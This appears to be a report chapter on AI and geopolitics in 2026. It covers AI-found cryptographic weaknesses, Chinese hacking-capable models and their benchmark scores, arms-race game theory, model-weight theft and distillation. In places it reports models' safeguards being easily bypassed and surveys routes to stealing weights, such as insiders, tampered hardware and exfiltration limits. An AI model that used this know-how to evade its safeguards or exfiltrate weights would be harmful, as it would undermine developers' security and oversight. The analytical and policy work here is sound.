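### Weaknesses in encryption

AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to resist future quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the design for two years before the model found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. Nobody had put HAWK into use, and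 its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by another Claude model on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded that this method did not break the US standards, though they expected others to improve it.

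The same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption because of other discoveries about cryptography already in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, The Record reported. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders cannot check that judgement because the governments have not published the discoveries.

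An intelligence agency can gain more from keeping a broken cipher secret than from keeping a software flaw secret. It can record a rival's encrypted messages for years and read them once it finds a weakness in the cipher. Switching to a better cipher protects only the rival's later messages. The agency also doesn't need access to the rival's network if it can intercept the traffic elsewhere. During the Second World War, Britain read messages that Germany had encrypted with the Enigma machine, and kept this secret from the public until the 1970s.

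A government that keeps such a discovery secret takes a risk if its own banks, companies and armed forces rely on the same cipher. In its November warning, the American government urged people to switch ciphers without revealing the weakness, which suggests that it at least partly put protecting its own side ahead of surprising a rival. It could choose differently if rival states adopt different ciphers. China is developing its own quantum-resistant standards, and an American agency that found a weakness only in those would have little reason to disclose it.

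## China's response to American hacking models

Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to dozens of organisations, none of them Chinese. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop exporting a less powerful version of the model. Chinese companies soon presented their own bug-finding systems, and China's minister of state security called American models a danger to China. The Chinese systems strengthened fears in the United States that the American lead was shrinking.

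### Tulongfeng

On 24 June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, presented an AI tool called Tulongfeng at a conference in Beijing. It searches software for unknown flaws, and he called it "China's version of Mythos". AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him arguing that a weapon able to change the balance of cyber attack and defence "cannot be held only by others". He said China could use such AI to protect its infrastructure and to gain an offensive advantage. Zhou also sits on China's top political advisory body.

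According to *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, Zhou said attackers and defenders had stayed roughly in balance for thirty years because serious flaws were hard to find. He said Mythos could find them in bulk, which made it a "cyber nuclear weapon" and a new strategic deterrent. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could see the weak points in Chinese systems but China could not see those in American systems. He thought China had already experienced this once, when foreign hackers hid in its networks for years.

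The nuclear comparison is loose, because a software flaw loses its value once someone repairs it. The fear of one-way transparency is more reasonable. Chinese organisations run much of the same software as American ones, so a search for flaws meant to protect Americans also reveals ways into Chinese networks, an example of Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview for offensive work by then.

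Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent less capable than American ones, and said China had to act before they caught up. Tulongfeng supplements an existing model with databases of flaws, automated tools and procedures written by 360's experts. As a rough illustration, 李 (2026) suggests in *让Agent挖漏洞*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, that a model scoring 80 points by itself might score 90 with this support.

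360 claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify either figure. 李 reports that the tool found old flaws in Windows, Office and Excel, and that Microsoft acknowledged them. Microsoft's acknowledgement is better evidence than 360's total, because Microsoft had no reason to promote 360. But it is evidence only that Tulongfeng can find flaws, and Mythos Preview alarmed governments mainly because it could also exploit them. Zhou's claim that Tulongfeng has "Mythos-equivalent capabilities" is therefore unproven.

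Even a tool that only finds flaws could help Chinese spies. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the Ministry of State Security could get access to these reports. 360 has also long reported flaws to Chinese regulators. At the same conference, Zhou launched an alliance that would offer 360's tools first to Chinese chip makers, software companies and infrastructure operators. He compared it to Project Glasswing.

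### Testing GLM-5.2 and its successor

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 eight days before Zhou's speech. The American security company Semgrep tested how well it could find a common website flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier in a request. Semgrep's *We Have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 39 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Code 32 per cent, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Each flaw GLM-5.2 found cost about 17 cents.

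Despite the title, Semgrep had compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos. A week later, 凤凰网科技's *美媒：智谱GLM-5.2漏洞挖掘能力达到Mythos水平* (2026) told Chinese readers in its headline that GLM-5.2 had reached Mythos's level at finding flaws. The article itself made a weaker claim, citing a report in The Verge that several researchers thought the two models comparable in some tests.

Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a large gap. Their *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the following scores.

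| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4.6 had produced hardly any working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test, so GLM-5.2 had not made the jump that caused the alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached much the same result, which makes it less likely that CAISI, an American agency, was favouring American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rates GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 in a simulated company network.

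GLM-5.2's advantages were price and availability. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit.

Z.ai came much closer in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that Z.ai claimed to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some about 40 years old.

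Outside tests supported part of this. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* found that GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8 at about a seventh of the price but trailed the newest American models. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had also found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. Anthropic benefits from alarm about Chinese models, but it gains nothing by exaggerating how close a competitor has come to matching its own. Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview in about four months, sooner than Anthropic had expected any competitor to, though American companies had moved further ahead by October.

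### Chen Yixin's article

In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, set out six risks from AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into a route through a network, and carry out complex attacks. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, and described a new phase of "fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

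Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. He also did not mention China's own operations, although the US Justice Department lists his ministry among the customers of the QScan hacking platform. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several zero-day vulnerabilities in a major security product. The group may not have used either of the models that Chen named.

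The article is good evidence that the American models worry the head of China's main civilian spy agency. It is weaker evidence that hacking is his chief concern, because his first warning was about hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation in China. He also criticised American export controls and presented AI as an "international public good". He did not announce a Chinese programme to match Mythos there, and Martin does not report one.

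### Moonshot's restraint

Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This suggests that Moonshot was not simply trying to build the strongest possible cyber weapon.

But the restraint was limited, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November, which let anyone with enough skill and computing power try to train the missing knowledge back in.

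The previous model, Kimi K3, had been well behind the American leaders. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench and found that it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. But K3 completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot therefore held back just as its models were becoming dangerous and restraint began to require a sacrifice.

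Z.ai also showed some caution, first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delaying publication of the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in a similar way four months earlier, so Chinese companies were copying American precautions as well as capabilities.

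### American fears and Trump's two "forces"

American alarm began with GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that anyone who downloads an open-source model can remove its safety controls and adapt it for hacking. It also reports a suspicion that GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had trained it on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. After the release of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests, and notes that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target in the ExploitBench tasks.

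Axios reported that some American companies were delaying models for security reasons while Chinese companies went ahead with theirs. Brockman's company and Anthropic both sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so the warnings served their business. The warnings could still be right, because AISI had also found that the gap was narrowing.

On 19 September Trump said he was forming an "AI Force". CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that he refused to let AI development slow down and dismissed as a hoax the idea that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might threaten human existence. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) describes it as a task force meant to coordinate the federal government's work so that America "continues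 to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The names recall the Space Force, which Trump created in his first term, but that is a branch of the US military.

The Super Intelligence Force may be the AI Force under another name. By early December, little was publicly known about the staff, budget or work of either. The AI Force is best understood as a promise, and the Super Intelligence Force as an announced task force with no visible record. The passages of Trump's October statement that ABC News quotes do not mention China or hacking. The two announcements are evidence that Trump wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, but not of a military build-up in response to Tulongfeng or GLM-5.3.

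### Whether this is an arms race

In an arms race, each side builds up its military because the other does, and faster than it normally would. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI did not fit this definition. He compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, and pointed out that AI took up less than one per cent of the American defence budget. He worried more that mutual fear would lead armed forces to use AI systems before testing them properly.

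*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that most scholars agree with Scharre about AI as a whole but accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military uses of AI. One of the works Hatz cites for this is by Scharre himself, with Megan Lamberth.

Models that can hack fit the label "arms race" better than AI in general does, because spies and soldiers can use them directly. In OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, the intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello argues that Mythos and Tulongfeng are turning the AI race into a cyber arms race. He expects governments to invest mostly in offence, because organisations repair flaws slowly and an attacker needs only one. The difficulty with his argument is that the same model can write software for paying customers, so it is hard to separate the weapon from the programming assistant.

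The definition requires a rivalry, and the United States and China have one. Each accuses the other of breaking into its networks, and Trump, Zhou and Chen all describe AI as a contest between countries.

An arms race also requires each side to react to the other, and so far the reaction has come mostly from China. 李 quotes Zhou as saying that if the other side has such a tool, China must have it too or take a beating. However, the same article describes Tulongfeng as the result of two years' work, so 360 started long before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Washington restricted exports and Trump promised to stay ahead, but there is no public evidence that an American company made a model better at hacking because of a Chinese one.

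Technical progress has been unusually fast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even AISI's revised estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting trend. But AI also improved rapidly at mathematics and programming, so rivalry in cyberspace need not be the cause. In judging whether this is an arms race, the pace of military effort matters more than test scores. Cyber Command's new AI budget and rising number of missions suggest that American effort is growing, but China publishes no comparable figures.

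The military purpose of these models is partly established. The NSA reportedly tested Mythos Preview for use in attacks, Chinese state-affiliated groups use open-weight models, and Zhou openly mentioned offensive advantage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes arms race dynamics in military AI as "already observable", although its evidence comes mainly from battlefields in smaller wars. However, the companies that build the models still sell most of their services to civilians.

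The competition over hacking models is therefore closer to an arms race than the competition over AI in general. It does not yet fully meet the definition, because there is evidence of only one country reacting to the other, and nobody outside the two governments can measure the military effort.

Commercial motives could explain much of the same behaviour. CAISI reports that Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July. That is roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. A company that investors value so highly needs to show that it is catching up with the Americans. Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but it made hacking a main selling point of GLM-5.3 after outsiders praised the earlier model's skill at finding flaws. 360 sells security products, and its new alliance gives it a ready group of customers.

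The release of open weights also fits a commercial explanation better than a military one. A government that thought it had a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its rival download it. Hatz, drawing on research on the race to the Moon, notes that prestige may also matter.

Commercial and military motives can reinforce each other. Arms manufacturers seek profits, and governments that fear a rival buy more weapons. Without the rivalry between the US and China, Z.ai and Anthropic would probably still build better programming models, because customers pay for them, but export bans, secret military uses and appeals for a national version of Mythos would be much less likely.

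### Trust and the prize for winning

Even governments that would prefer to avoid a race may start one if they do not trust each other. In a simple game that illustrates this, the United States and China must each decide whether to hold back on hacking models or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table lists illustrative payoffs for each outcome, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
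|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does best if both hold back, and worst if it holds back while the other races. Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. If the United States also holds back, it can expect 3*p*. If it races, it can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better only when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. Beijing faces the same calculation. Two governments that both want restraint will therefore race if each thinks the other is more likely than not to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs assurance that the other will hold back.

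If racing while the other side holds back is worth 4 instead of 2, the expected value of racing is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. This is always one more than the 3*p* from holding back. Trust alone cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

The shift from one game to the other is gradual. If the payoff from racing alone is 2.5, restraint is the better choice only when a government is more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back. At 2.9 it needs to be about 91 per cent sure, and at 3 or more, restraint is never the better choice, however confident the government is.

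Hidden capabilities lower the trust on which the first game depends. Suppose Washington starts with a 40 per cent belief that China is holding back, then looks for a secret programme and finds nothing. If its spies would detect such a programme three times in four, the belief should rise to about 73 per cent, and Washington should hold back. If they would detect it only one time in ten, the belief should rise to just 43 per cent, and Washington should race. The lower detection rate may be more realistic, because a model trained for hacking may look like any other model in a data centre. Chen's and Zhou's statements can also lower trust, because a government that fears being left behind has a motive to race in secret.

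A government may put the prize for racing alone well above 3 if it expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist. Anthropic's call for a decisive American lead and Trump's promises to stay ahead both encourage that belief.

The test results suggest that racing alone brings a smaller benefit, because if Z.ai can come close to Mythos Preview in four months, a government's advantage may be brief. The benefit is smaller only if a few months are too short to do lasting harm, and a state could secure many hidden footholds in that time. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a narrow gap between competitors creates particular risks, and in which spending on safety can backfire by encouraging each side to deploy immature systems sooner.

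The game simplifies a lot. Companies make many of the decisions, and they can hold back partly, as Moonshot did. Governments also face the choice again with each new model, so they could reward restraint and punish cheating if they could detect them. Open-weight models make some detection possible, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and measure its abilities itself. It could not do the same with a model the Ministry of State Security kept secret, and Beijing cannot inspect the models the NSA uses.

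## Theft and copying of AI models

Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview by training its own model, but stealing the American model might have been quicker. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and years of research, but the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, fit on a few hard drives. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American think tank RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

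Hacking could therefore change who leads in AI. The size of the effect depends on what the thief takes and whether the thief has the computing power to use it.

### What a rival can take

A state that copied a model's weights could run the model immediately, without the developer monitoring its use, and could remove its safeguards with further training. Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND put the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The state could also study the weights for clues to how the developer had made them. But it would not know everything needed to build the next model, so the stolen model would fall behind as the developer released better ones.

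Stolen training methods and code take longer to put to use than a stolen model, but may be more valuable in the end. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites research showing that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained two years' worth of methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. The study's example is training models on people's ratings of their answers. A rival that had learned of this technique before its publication would not have gained a working model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. It would still have needed its own chips, data and skilled engineers.

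Stolen chip designs would take even longer to become useful. They could help a country build better data centres in a few years, but they are of little use without a factory that can make the chips, and export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chip-making machines.

A rival can also use a model's answers to train another model, a method called distillation. This can pass on selected skills, such as programming or step-by-step reasoning, but it does not reproduce the whole model, and the rival must still build and train its own.

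Copying a model does not copy the computing power needed to run it. If China stole an American model but had a tenth as many chips to run it on, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. That might be plenty for a single intelligence operation, but it would be a serious handicap in serving hundreds of millions of users or using AI agents to research the next model.

### RAND's five security levels

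RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking, such as using a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment or, at the extreme, breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The experts largely agreed that company insiders were a significant danger.

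RAND then defined five levels of security by the attackers each should usually stop. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Log-ins that require more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff computers |
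| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network |

The level 4 limit on how fast data can leave works because model weights are large. If the weights take up two terabytes, an intruder who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs about five and a half hours to copy them. If the hardware limits this to one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the defenders far longer to notice. The limit does not protect training methods. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most valuable methods are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

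The leading laboratories say little about which level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic announced tighter security for its new model, Claude Opus 4, including limits on the flow of data out of the computers that held the weights. It designed these measures mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This level of protection is closest to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's levels since February 2025 and recommends about level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but this does not show which level the company has reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of the researchers' own scale, which covers training methods.

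The American government has been no more specific. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to protect data centres and models but does not specify a level of security. On the public evidence, a determined Chinese or Russian operation would have a reasonable chance of stealing models from at least some laboratories. AI may improve that chance. In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether attackers could obtain large numbers of zero-day vulnerabilities. Two years later, Mythos Preview was finding them in every major operating system. Laboratories can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but this would not prevent a bribed employee from helping an attacker.

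### Known thefts and the Ding case

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, but this is weak evidence that none has. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying the weights also leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

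In the known leaks of AI models, no one had to defeat a laboratory's defences. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and read staff conversations about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual.

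The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, a network card that carries data quickly between machines, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The indictment alleged that pasting the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs helped him avoid immediate detection.

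While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing power.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI said he had stolen "on behalf of China's government", but the judge, Vince Chhabria, did not think prosecutors had proved it. In August Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage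 by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He has appealed. The US government continued to treat the case as nationally important, and in October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

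As far as the charges show, Ding did not take any model's weights, and his start-up still needed money, chips and engineers. No public evidence suggests that his theft helped China catch up. The case is more worrying as evidence about security, because a disorganised employee with no spy agency behind him copied secrets for almost a year from a company with some of the industry's best defences.

### Distillation and the advisory of September 2026

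In distillation, a developer sends a strong model thousands of questions, keeps the good answers, and uses them to train its own model. This requires no insider at the company that made the strong model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and produced 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

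In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. It gets them by asking questions, as any customer does, without obtaining the weights. Distillation is legal, and companies in many countries use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so a rival that trains on them may be breaking a contract. If it also uses false identities to get round a ban, it may be committing fraud, but it still hasn't entered the American company's network. RAND nevertheless includes distillation among its 38 methods, because a good enough imitation could give a rival much of what it would gain from the original.

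On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that hide where a request comes from. According to the agencies, the companies' software switched to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies also allege that the companies got models to write out their reasoning, which is more useful for training than a bare answer.

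Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists the models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in late September 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. DeepSeek had published the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for free under a permissive licence. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason for caution about its details.

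The companies had made similar accusations earlier. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google observed attempts to distil its Gemini models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies are well placed to detect such campaigns because they can see the accounts, payments and questions. However, they cannot see what a Chinese developer did with the answers, and they have a commercial interest in portraying their rivals as imitators.

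Reuters has evidence of distillation that does not rely on the American companies' claims. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers at Alibaba and at the delivery company Meituan had openly described training on answers from OpenAI's models. The documents show that Beijing encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

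China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The ministry was right that the technique is ordinary, but its reported reply does not address the false accounts and disguised traffic. At talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but had made no concrete commitments.

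Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). This helps China's case only a little, because the Chinese companies published those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid what they accuse their rivals of doing.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The three agencies made a similarly strong claim to the official's, describing distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development.

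The amount of distilled data does not show how much it contributed to a model, because even a small amount could matter a great deal. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. But most of the 14.8 trillion were ordinary text, from which a model learns language and facts, while a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples at the end of training can teach it to reason through a problem.

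DeepSeek's spending is a better guide to how much it relied on copying. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. A firm that relied mainly on copying answers would hardly need that many servers, so DeepSeek was probably also doing a good deal of its own research.

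Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities gained through distillation might not last. He expected American companies to get better at detecting and blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers worried that too much distillation would leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If American companies cut off access and Chinese models then fall further behind, distillation was probably the main reason for their progress, but if the gap stays the same, it was not. So far, Chinese models have followed the American ones closely without overtaking them. Copying could explain this, but so could skilled engineers working with fewer chips.

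Blocking distillation also has drawbacks. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A company that suspects the wrong customer would give an honest user worse answers without telling them.

Distillation also weakens American export controls. When a Chinese developer sends a hard question to Claude, an American data centre does the computing, and the developer can reuse the answer as often as it likes. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was why distillation appealed to companies short of computing power.

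### Whether security decides the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for putting security first in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them, and that a lead in AI would then be worth little. The argument is strongest if AI soon does much of the research on its successors, because whoever stole a model could also use it to develop better ones.

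China has less to gain from stealing American models because its own open-weight models are not far behind. The US government's testers rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as good at hacking as an American model from February. If Chinese developers can match a new American model six months after its release, and spies can steal it after two, the theft gains China four months. Those months could matter in a crisis, but China would still be near the front without any theft. Chinese companies also publish their model weights, which American laboratories are trying to protect. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper, open alternative. If businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, better security at American laboratories will not win them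 back.

Theft would be worth far more if the American lead grew. Suppose an American laboratory kept a model for its own use and Chinese developers needed two years to match it. Spies who stole it after two months would save China 22 months. A laboratory that far ahead therefore needs better security than one with a lead of a few months. A shortage of computing power would still limit what China could do with a stolen model, which is why the United States guards chips as well as models.

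Security could therefore help decide the race, along with chips, talent and the ability to win customers. It matters most for models that their developers hold back, such as Mythos Preview, and for unpublished training methods. It can do little to prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers.

### Secrecy and the state

Some people who worry about theft expect it to bring the laboratories and the government closer together. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model, and the US government responds by tightening its control over the laboratory's security.

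According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a laboratory seeking protection against the most capable states might have to move its most sensitive research into isolated, shielded buildings, vet its staff to government standards, restrict their travel and conversations, and tell each researcher only what the job requires. Some of these measures might be impossible without government help, and some would take years to prepare. They would also slow the work, because researchers make progress by discussing one another's ideas, and strict vetting could drive away foreign scientists.

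AI laboratories have become more secretive, much of it because of commercial rivalry. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition as well as safety. When it released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for others to train their own models on it, but also harder for outside scientists to study.

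AI companies' ties with the state have also grown, though mostly for reasons other than fear of copying. Anthropic engineers reportedly worked inside the NSA to help the agency use Mythos Preview, and the Pentagon wants AI for its own operations. The September 2026 advisory more clearly reflects fear of copying. It urges AI companies to share information about suspected distillation, including with the government. If a state stole a frontier model and the public found out, pressure for much closer government control would probably follow. Defences against theft would also protect a laboratory from intruders trying to sabotage its models, which could give a government a second reason to insist on them.

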